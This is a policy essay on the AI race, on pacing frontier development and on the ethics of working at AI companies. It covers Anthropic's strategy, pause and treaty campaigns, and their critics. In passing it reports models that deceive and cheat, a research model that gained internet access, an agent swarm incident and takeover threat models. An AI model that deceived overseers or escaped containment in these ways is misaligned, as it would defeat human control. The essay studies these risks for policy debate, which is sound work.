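The race has therefore not taken AI out of politics, but it has weakened political control, more over pace than over direction. Americans still argue about direction and sometimes win, for instance on copyright, children's safety and where to build data centres. The state laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to explain and report what they do, without limiting how fast they go. A limit on data centres may slow AI down, but local people usually want one because of their electricity bills or water supply.

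Companies and the White House still mostly decide the pace of frontier AI. Garekar found that Congress had not attempted a comprehensive AI law by mid-September 2026. The race argument is probably only one cause, since Congress has also failed for many years to pass a general privacy law. But the argument gives members who would rather not act a respectable reason not to, and it leaves those who want a limit to prove that it would be harmless. Congress could change this by asking the administration to estimate how much lead a given limit would sacrifice and what benefits that lead would bring.

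## AI companies that warn of the danger and build anyway

The people who run the leading AI companies largely set the pace of the technology, and they also say it could lead to human extinction. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, points out that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all said that reducing this risk should be a global priority. Benton, who left Anthropic in August 2026, describes a dilemma that many safety researchers at AI companies believe they face. They think that less conscientious people will take their place if their companies stop, which is the replaceability argument, but that they may take part in enormous harm if the companies carry on.

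### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that someone else will do the work anyway in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Hardly anyone would accept this excuse from a hired killer. But people who judge actions only by their consequences will find it hard to refute.

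Glover distinguishes the argument that someone else would do the work anyway from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total harm. Similarly, an engineer who brings a dangerous AI system one hour closer can't dismiss that hour as insignificant if a thousand colleagues are doing the same. But if a substitute would have contributed the same hour, refusing the job would not have delayed the system.

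Glover answered the weapons scientist by looking at side effects. Someone who turns down the job can do more useful research, and may make such work less respectable among colleagues. He also won't look like a hypocrite if he criticises those who accept it. These small effects can spiral, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. But Glover didn't think side effects always settle the matter. He thought an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job. He was also wary of refusing simply to avoid being personally involved, because other people may suffer as a result.

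MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) uses similar reasoning to compare careers. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and the next-best applicant would have saved nine, taking the job saves only one extra life a week. MacAskill extends this to morally controversial jobs, such as engineering for a petrochemical company, where the worker could donate much of a high salary. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation MacAskill co-founded, at first promoted the idea, but its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) apologises for having presented it too simply. The argument shows that a person's real effect is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller. An employer may fail to find anyone else, and the best candidate is often much better than the second best, so the harm a person adds by taking a harmful job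 can still be great.

The replaceability argument has a weak form, that refusing to take part changes nothing, and a strong form, that my taking part makes the outcome better. Let h be the harm I would do in a job, k the harm a replacement would do, and r the probability that anyone replaces me. Taking the job adds h − rk to the expected harm. The weak form holds only if this is close to zero, which usually means that a replacement is almost certain and would do about as much harm as I would. The strong form holds only if it is negative, so k must be greater than h/r. If r is 80 per cent, my replacement would have to do over 25 per cent more harm than I would.

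Even if the weak form is true, it only removes an objection to taking the job. The strong form gives a reason to take it but is harder to establish, especially for someone founding a company, because a new company adds a competitor, while a new employee usually fills a vacancy. The founders have to show that their company will be more careful than the others and that its presence won't make the others hurry.

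### Anthropic's case for building

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares AI's likely impact to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, and admits that the company is not confident it will go well. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, justified building such systems to the US Senate by saying that safety research has to use frontier models, so somebody has to have them. In a passage quoted by Hacker News commenter kouteiheika, Anthropic calls its approach a "calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have careful developers at the frontier than to leave it to less careful ones.

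The bet therefore depends on the inevitability argument, or at least on the claim that nobody will stop AI soon. It also depends on the company staying careful. Matuschak, in notes on Anthropic's "Core Views", objected early on that the document left out incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. In an online discussion of the same document, *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, one commenter reported hearing from an employee that the company wanted to be near the front but not at it, to avoid speeding up the race. If that was the plan, the company was no longer following it by September 2026, when Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Anthropic as winning the race it was warning about.

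Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long accepted much of the race argument. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he called the objection that China will jump ahead if America slows down "absolutely correct". His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". A few paragraphs later, he rejected the belief that doom is inevitable as false and self-fulfilling. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in AI's arrival might be self-fulfilling too, but Amodei didn't consider this. The essay also lists AI companies among the dangers, which Amodei found "somewhat awkward" to say, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He nevertheless wanted only limited rules until there was stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger".

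Four months later, Anthropic set out its view of China in *2028* (2026), which argues that democracies must lead in AI, and that tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models could "lock in a 12-24 month lead". According to the paper, a close race would be bad for safety because companies would release models without proper precautions and governments would hesitate to regulate. As evidence, it reports that only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of the previous year, and that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests under a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

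This evidence supports the strong form of the replaceability argument on misuse, since a model that refuses to help with a bioweapon is clearly better than one that doesn't. It is less relevant to the risk of losing control of a superintelligence, which no developer knows how to prevent with confidence. Like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic wanted a bigger lead partly to allow for caution. The paper also recommends that democracies adopt AI faster, and doesn't mention slowing its development.

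### From a big lead to a slower pace

In September Amodei proposed slowing down. He still thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 models could deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could study such behaviour directly. He thought an extra year or two of research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) could greatly reduce the danger. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one in the Hugging Face incident could take over the internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

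The change is consistent with what he had written in January. He had said that stronger action should wait for stronger evidence, and then the evidence came. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this straight away.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with help from their governments.
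3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian states, as far as they can verify compliance.

In this view, democracies may still slow down only by as much as they lead China, and stopping remains "both infeasible and undesirable", as Amodei wrote in November. In the same sentence, though, he promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The company can therefore stop, so he must mean that getting everyone else to stop as well is infeasible. This constraint depends on what others do, so an agreement could in principle remove it.

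OpenAI's position is similar. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of the company heads who backed Amodei's proposal. Parekh (2026) records in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of their companies, had dissented two days earlier. Later that month, Altman told the UN Security Council that "we have a choice in front of us".

### Who decides how much lead to spend

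Amodei argues that AI development can be slowed only so much. This is a claim of necessity, so the four questions drawn from Habermas and his critics apply to it. Its purpose is fairly clear. Amodei fears that China could use a lead in AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones, and that Chinese projects would take risks that American companies are trying to avoid.

It is less clear who chose to accept a greater risk of losing control of AI to achieve that end. Voters may well want to stay ahead of China, but no legislature has decided how much danger is acceptable in return. Amodei recognises this gap. He writes that society "must have a say" and that pacing would give it time for public deliberation. In a June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had compared political institutions to Tolkien's talking tree Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello.

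Anthropic helps produce the constraint it cites. Amodei admits that being the leading company "also accelerates the field", and each new Claude model gives rivals in both countries something to catch up with. The proposal does best on the question of joint change, because its second and third steps attempt it. In their July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatories, employees of AI developers point out that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down could be breaking competition law, so they need the government's help.

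Karpf agrees with much of Amodei's diagnosis but doesn't think the industry should police itself. He denies that anything about AI's future is inevitable, and argues that new technologies develop where the money is and that regulation changes where the money is. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares and reportedly expected to tell investors about a potential market of more than $30 trillion.

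Amodei has since asked for laws. His November essay proposes compulsory risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast companies can use AI to improve AI, and pacing. The government could block both the release of a dangerous model and its use inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as also saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect companies from being sued. If Congress passed all this, companies would lose a good deal of control over the pace of development, which is evidence against the suspicion that the proposal is only for show. It would still leave the biggest question, whether to build superintelligence at all, mostly outside the discussion. Amodei is entitled to argue for building it, but by calling a halt infeasible, he gives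 legislators a reason not to consider the question.

### What counts as a lead

A rule that democracies may slow down by the size of their lead works only if people can measure the lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei never says what leading means, even though a country can be ahead in models and behind in robots or factories. A higher test score matters militarily only if it lets one side do something the other can't counter. Bauschard also finds it contradictory that Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, yet assumes that China's AI would obey the Chinese state.

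Amodei could answer that he worries about both outcomes because either would be bad. Anthropic had also partly defined the lead in May, when it divided the competition into the intelligence of models, their use at home, their spread abroad, and political stability during the economic transition. It ranked intelligence first but gave no way of combining the four, so it is hard to say when the lead has been lost.

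In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) prefers to measure computing power, of which America has about nine times as much as China. As AI takes over more of the research, computers increasingly act as researchers, so the country with more of them can make up lost time. On this view, pacing might slow America little or not at all overall, and America could pause for much longer than the 93-day gap between models would allow. The same rule can therefore justify very different speeds, depending on which measure someone chooses.

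A country that slows AI development while its rivals continue can lose its lead. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice America's lead, but this can be true only if China slows down too or if the lead lies in something that a pause doesn't use up, such as chips. This is one reason he wants tighter export controls alongside the slowdown.

Several Chinese commentators in Qi's Global Times article argue that the calls to slow down and the refusal to do so share one aim, to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, says companies want their rivals to slow down "while they keep running". Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, thinks Americans expect other countries to treat the US as the US would treat them.

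The charge is partly right, since Amodei and the White House both want America to stay ahead, though a state newspaper had a strong motive to present the dispute this way. They differ over how much of that lead to give up for safety, which matters a great deal to anyone worried about an accident. The commentators also reveal a practical problem with Amodei's plan, which is that Chinese leaders who see a slowdown as containment have little reason to join its third step.

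### Whether a careful company speeds up the others

Critics have long said that each careful entrant speeds up the field. OpenAI began in 2015 partly because its founders did not trust Google to develop AI safely, and Anthropic's founders thought OpenAI was not careful enough. Each new company hired researchers, raised money and gave the existing ones another rival. In 2023 a participant in the discussion of "Core Views" feared that races between OpenAI and Anthropic, "the two ostensibly safety-minded orgs", were speeding up progress.

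In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, an extra team can make a race more dangerous. With μ = 1, enmity of 0.5 and two teams that don't know anyone's capability, both choose complete safety in equilibrium. Adding a third team lowers the safety level to 1/(3 × 0.5), or two thirds, which means a one in three chance of disaster. Enmity would have to fall from 0.5 to one third to restore complete safety. But the model assumes that the newcomer cuts safety as readily as everyone else, and Anthropic would deny that it does. It also assumes that teams never copy each other's precautions.

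Amodei relies on such copying, which he calls the "race to the top". He means showing that responsible practices are possible and then using competition to spread them, rather than rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His best example is recruitment. When researchers choose Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. He has seen similar effects among customers and in the media.

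This is plausible, though it is the company head's own account. Less than three weeks after Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, its main American rivals promised in the White House Accord to use outside evaluators. Anthropic's example may have helped, but so may the recent incidents and pressure from the White House.

Companies are most likely to copy practices that are cheap or that attract staff. Slowing down is expensive and doesn't appeal to most researchers. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so induces others to join both races. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's precautions are woefully inadequate. Amodei acknowledges a tension. He says that a company that isn't leading can still set an example, but that leading companies have more influence. If so, Anthropic could give up some influence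 to put less pressure on its rivals.

Whether Anthropic has reduced the overall danger depends on how much its example improves other companies and how much competing with it speeds them up, and nobody has measured either. Amodei says the company's record validates the strategy, but we can't tell from it what OpenAI and Google would have done without Anthropic.

### How much time the delays of 2026 gained

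Both companies have shown they can stop some of their work. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI was pausing some reinforcement learning, a kind of training based on rewards, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and now trains frontier models without live internet access. Four days before that pause, Ma had predicted that no company would slow down.

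Anthropic planned its delay rather than responding to an accident. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, so investors evidently didn't expect caution on this scale to cost much.

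The six-week delay may not gain much time either. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The group suspects that its model slightly underestimates the effect. The group expects a larger effect from the 14-day wait, which could postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up.

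A waiting period delays progress less than one might expect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Even the longer delay is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could make a big difference. Gould and Bostock use the AI Futures Project's own model, so their results aren't independent confirmation, and nobody can yet test such a model against events.

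Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says Anthropic is offering to slow down to 85. The comparison accurately conveys how small the offered slowdown is, though it undervalues a little what a first experiment may teach companies and regulators about running longer waits.

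Lifland would first pause AI research and use the time to seek an international agreement. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Though a critic of Amodei, he still accepts a version of the race argument, but he wants America to test the argument's premise about China before acting on it.

### Staff who leave

Employees face the replaceability argument in its original form. In early September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not have a plan yet. Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic, though according to Benton he puts the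 chance that AI kills everyone above 10 per cent.

Coxon told Time magazine that colleagues stayed in their jobs out of a kind of fatalism, saying that "people have accepted that the whole race is happening" and try to make their own work as safe as they can. This is one person's impression, but it fits Benton's. It also shows how the race argument can turn into the inevitability argument inside a company, when people who might have objected to the race come to accept it as a given.

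A month later, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, quoted Coxon's remark in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He grants that employees have real reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough. He rejects the claim that America must beat China, and each company's claim that it must beat the others, because none of them is prepared to build AI safely.

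That last point doesn't quite refute the strong form of the replaceability argument, which compares one developer with another. If a careful company had a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a careless one had 30 per cent, it would matter which of them built advanced AI first, even though neither was safe. Bengio's case is stronger where it resembles Glover's. People who leave can do other useful work, for example at LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop safer AI, so he was also recruiting. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero. People who leave can also speak more freely, and others may follow them. Benton, who had already left Anthropic to join the independent evaluator METR, says Coxon's resignation prompted him to explain his reasons publicly.

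The right choice probably depends on the job. If an excellent engineer who makes models more capable is hard to replace, as 80,000 Hours' reasoning suggests, their leaving would slow the company a little. But an excellent safety researcher may be just as hard to replace, and a company that lost many of them might continue at the same speed with fewer precautions. Neither the engineer nor the researcher can easily say that leaving would change nothing. Amodei's account of recruitment suggests that a few candidates can change what a rival company does just by explaining why they turned it down.

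## Campaigners for a pause or a treaty

Some people who fear advanced AI don't want anyone to build it yet, however carefully. This view was once unusual even among safety researchers. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) describes repeated conversations with colleagues who had been willing to spend years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but thought it hopelessly ambitious to persuade people not to build a dangerous one. Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, suspected that many of them saw technology as an "inevitable path".

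### Slowing AI as an ordinary choice

Grace replies that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Most possible machines are useless, and she thinks an AI that would probably kill its makers is one of them. AI Impacts has also collected cases in which people held back valuable technologies. Other valuable technologies develop slowly even though nobody objects to them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think. But this example is weak evidence about AI today, because penicillin was hard to purify and few people were trying, whereas AI developers have thousands of researchers and enormous budgets.

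She also thinks people move so easily from "eventually" to "whatever anyone decides" because they treat any pressure above zero as if it were unlimited, and so count a delay that can't last for ever as no delay.

Grace compares several games to argue against the race argument. In an ordinary arms race, a country loses one unit by building, and a country that builds alone takes ten from the other. Each country should then build regardless of what the other does. Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a probability p that everyone loses ten and nobody takes anything. If the other country holds back, building is worth 9 − 20p and holding back is worth 0, so a country should build only if p is below 45 per cent. If the other country builds, building is worth −1 − 10p and holding back is worth −10, so a country should build only if p is below 90 per cent. Between those two figures, each country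 should do what the other does. Grace works through the case where p is 50 per cent.

She made these numbers up, and she scored extinction as no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 instead of 10, the lower figure falls from 45 to about 8 per cent. The upper one stays at 90, because holding back doesn't protect us from a disaster the rival causes. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent then faces the trust dilemma again, and should hold back if the rival does and race if it doesn't.

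Grace also asks who "we" are when people say that we can't slow down because China won't. If only fear of China stops America from limiting AI, China is in an excellent position to propose a limit. Scientists, investors, chipmakers, legislators and the public can all slow AI too, for instance by refusing to fund it. They don't need to understand it well, because badly informed rules usually slow things down anyway. This is nearly the opposite of Schelsky's view that only experts can find the right course. But not all the methods she suggests are democratic, since she guesses that convincing the ten most important heads of AI companies would be enough for a decent slowdown.

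### The open letters of 2023 and 2025

Thousands of people signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which came out three months after Grace's essay and eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all developers to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It asked whether machines should take over even fulfilling jobs and whether people should build minds that might replace humans. It said such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

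These are practical questions in Habermas's sense, but the proposed remedy was mostly technical. Developers and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would check that companies followed them. Governments would impose a moratorium only if the companies didn't act quickly. The signatories also wanted new regulators, liability for harm and better-funded public institutions. But even if a protocol made a system safe, people would still have to decide whether to let it take over fulfilling jobs.

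The letter's organisers denied that AI's development was inevitable, pointing out that societies had already paused other work, including human cloning. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), they answered the race argument by saying that nobody "wins" by developing an uncontrollable system, and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. The point about catching up may have been right in 2023, but it would be much weaker now, since six months is about twice the lag that Raschka measured for the best Chinese open-weight model.

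No leading company paused. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian six months later that many company heads had privately wanted to stop but felt trapped by competition. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

In October 2025 the same institute published a shorter and stricter demand, the Statement on Superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives its full text. The signatories want a ban on building superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supports it. Developers would have to show that superintelligence was safe and that the public wanted it, which would reverse the burden of proof that the race argument creates in Washington.

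Several signatories also argue that people can get AI's benefits without accepting superintelligence. They want AI tools for particular problems, such as curing diseases. This raises again the question of which kinds of AI to build, which the race argument tends to treat as settled. But the Statement doesn't explain how to stop a rival who refuses to join.

Of all these campaigns, the Statement gives the public the clearest role, because scientists alone could not lift the ban. It leaves open how to measure public support, which could be by poll, referendum or parliamentary vote. The institute's own poll found that 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, while 5 per cent supported the present lack of regulation. Tegmark's conclusion that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" goes too far, because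 people can want regulation and still want to win the race.

### A race that nobody can win

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, because developers don't know how to control which goals an AI develops. In *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, part of the book's online supplement, they conclude that it makes no difference whether the "good guys" or the "bad guys" build it.

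Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence would have decisive power, but think the AI itself would hold that power, not its builder. If they are right, a rival's victory is no worse than our own, and the race argument fails. They also think an agreement is possible. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they argue that any government that understood the danger would want a treaty to protect its own people, and point out that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons.

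They admit that a reckless state might go ahead if AI had a 95 per cent chance of bringing it wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Their hopes for a treaty therefore depend on governments coming to share their near-certainty. The Lawfare review of the book finds that three questions remain open: how hard it is to make AI do what people intend, whether an AI that didn't would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI. The first two bear on whether there is a danger at all, whereas someone could be sure of the danger without knowing exactly how it would unfold.

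Yudkowsky and Soares look mainly to world leaders to decide. They think the main obstacle is that those leaders don't yet see the danger.

### What the developers' employees asked for

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for much less. They wanted an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI, but did not yet call for a slowdown. They rejected only the claim that competitive pressure must always prevent an agreement.

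They left open who would eventually decide to use the tools. Some individual signatories were clearer in their comments in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted democratic processes to decide the pace, and said this was impossible unless the public knew what companies were training and using internally. His colleague Micah Carroll wanted governments to be able to impose an indefinite ban.

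Soares called the statement progress but thought it played down the danger. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge's chance of disaster was 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent, officials would close it immediately, rather than begin by saying that it could improve people's commutes. He is right about the tone, but fewer people would probably have signed a blunter statement. Even with the mild wording, one count based on LinkedIn figures found that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

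### Forecasts that sound like fate

All these campaigners reject the inevitability argument because they say people can stop or slow AI. But critics suspect that some of them repeat the argument in another form. The employees wrote that companies "could be close to automating AI research". Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared what might follow to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A reader might easily conclude that such a chain reaction is coming and that people can only prepare for it.

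But Gao's next sentence is about coordinating to slow the race, so he was predicting what will happen if nobody acts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, makes this condition explicit by giving separate probabilities to futures in which governments and companies respond differently. He became more hopeful after the employees published their statement, which he would not have done if he thought AI's course was fixed.

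This reply works only as long as people remember the condition. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2030 without a treaty and a 20 per cent chance with one, and thinks a treaty has a 10 per cent chance of happening. The overall forecast is then 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20, or 56 per cent. A newspaper that prints only the 56 leaves out the forecaster's most useful estimate, that a treaty would cut the chance of superintelligence by two thirds.

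Warnings about AI can also lead people to build it. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, because his writing got many people interested in it and he helped DeepMind find funding. Altman may have been teasing an opponent. But Aschenbrenner also took the prospect of rapid progress as a reason to race, so forecasters can't assume that everyone who believes them will become more cautious.

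### When survival settles everything

A criticism harder to answer is that "survival requires a halt" leaves people as little to decide as "survival requires speed". Greven saw this problem in the West German protest movements of the 1980s. Radical critics of technology said that nuclear power and similar technologies raised a new category of problem, because the risks were incalculable, the consequences were irreversible, and future generations would bear them without having been asked. They concluded that ordinary politics could not legitimately settle such matters. Greven objected that they were trying to remove their own conclusion from political conflict, as Schelsky had done with his. He did not deny the dangers, but insisted that people still had to decide.

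Greven also disliked how concern for survival displaced every other question. The most radical critics saw the question of how people should live together as a luxury for intellectuals who hadn't understood how little time was left. Greven thought this question might be central to the danger, because political and social arrangements had produced the threat and people would have to change them to remove it.

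Some of today's campaigners do write in the way he criticised. Yudkowsky said that anything short of an effective treaty to shut AI down would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*. He and Soares would accept military force, and even war, to stop a country that insisted on building superintelligence. Like Bessent's remark about China pulling ahead, this implies that no sacrifice would be too great to prevent the feared outcome.

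Elected politicians can reason like this too. In a September statement (New York State Assembly, 2026), lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe. They asked the companies to agree among themselves on how to do it. This is understandable given the urgency, but it lets the companies whose haste alarmed the lawmakers set the terms.

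Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably reply that almost everyone wants to survive, so if building superintelligence meant near-certain death, there would be little left to debate about ends. They give reasons for predicting this and say what odds would weaken their case, so opponents can argue with them, whereas Schelsky offered no such test. Their conclusion becomes more political as the risk falls. If the chance of extinction were 10 per cent, people would have to weigh it against cures for diseases and fear of a rival. I think nearly all of them should refuse the risk, but that is a judgement about what matters, which engineers can't make for everyone else.

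Supporters of a halt also say that it keeps options open. A country that halts by mistake can start again, but nobody can undo an extinction. This asymmetry is the best argument for waiting when experts disagree, but waiting can also do permanent harm. One of Grace's own examples is an American ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium. The ban lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Trials might not have produced a vaccine, but lifting the ban could not reverse any deaths that a vaccine would have prevented.

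### Who would run a halt

MIRI has also drafted a treaty, which shows most clearly who might be in charge. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Intelligence agencies and police would track down existing AI chips. Anyone with more than 16 top-end chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

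The treaty would also ban some research, because better training methods would otherwise make its computing limits ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After five years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take 10²⁴/3⁵, or about 4 × 10²¹. That is below even the limit for monitoring, so anyone could train it without permission. To prevent this, governments would interview researchers, encourage whistleblowers and gather intelligence on the few thousand or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills.

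At first, only the United States and China would sit on the council that governs the agreement. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. Their suggested conditions for ending the halt include a consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work, and strong protection against misuse. Leaders could add other conditions, such as dealing with unemployment. The list does not include public support, although the paper cites the Statement on Superintelligence, which requires it. An Indian or Brazilian citizen could therefore live under the halt for decades with almost no influence on when it ended.

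Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but answer that the present course is worse because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. The comparison is fair and makes a council of two governments look relatively democratic, but it leaves out other ways to halt AI development, including some that need less surveillance.

A treaty would also need ratification, which in the United States normally requires the votes of two thirds of the senators present. That would give elected representatives a far more direct say over the pace of AI than they have now. But American presidents make many international agreements without sending them to the Senate as treaties, and Chinese legislators don't face competitive elections. Senators would also vote only once, before the council began changing the thresholds. To address this, the treaty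 could expire unless legislatures renewed it.

Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* describes a simpler limit, a cap on how many gigawatts of new data centres America and China may build. Inspectors would visit the sites and track chips much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. Voters can understand a cap on data centres and already argue about where to build them. But the cap would stop useful computing along with dangerous research, and would gradually become less effective as methods improved.

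### Critics who doubt the catastrophe

Other critics reject inevitability but do not believe that superintelligence threatens humanity. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that AI's promoters and the people who predict doom both treat enormously powerful AI as inevitable, and both distract attention from what companies are doing now, such as exploiting workers and selling unreliable products. Bender had already called the 2023 letter a "hot mess", as techyes' *Ai industry pause open letter societal harms* reports, partly because such fears make AI companies look more powerful than they are. The letter's first footnote cites a paper she co-wrote, and she and her co-authors replied to the letter that companies should build machines that work for people, and that society had no duty to adapt to the priorities of a privileged few.

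Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue instead in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people and institutions kept control. They reject technological determinism. They expect AI to spread slowly because organisations such as hospitals have to test it and reorganise their work around it. They would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than keep powerful AI from most people, because they think restricting it would concentrate power and leave everyone more vulnerable.

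Later events have supported part of this argument more than the rest. Even Continuations, which supports a slowdown, says most companies are years away from making full use of current models. But the two developments that alarmed Amodei in 2026, the automation of AI research and the attack by a swarm of agents, did not depend on hospitals or factories, which adopt technology slowly. These developments make it harder to dismiss loss of control as a distraction, although they don't prove that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

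Bender and Hanna's charge that campaigners treat advanced AI as inevitable doesn't hold for Grace, who spends much of her essay refuting inevitability, for the Statement on Superintelligence, which assumes that people can refuse, or for Yudkowsky and Soares, whose title begins with "if". The charge partly fits the 2023 letter, whose signatories wanted to "give society a chance to adapt", and the employees' statement, which treats slowing down as a way "to realize AI's potential". People who sign such statements have largely accepted that advanced AI will be built and are arguing about how fast.

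The charge of advertising is also strongest against the employees, since a company may impress investors by saying that its product could soon run the company's own laboratory. But the employees asked for the means to restrain their own industry, which would be an unusual way to advertise. The charge is weakest against the Statement's demand that nobody build the product.

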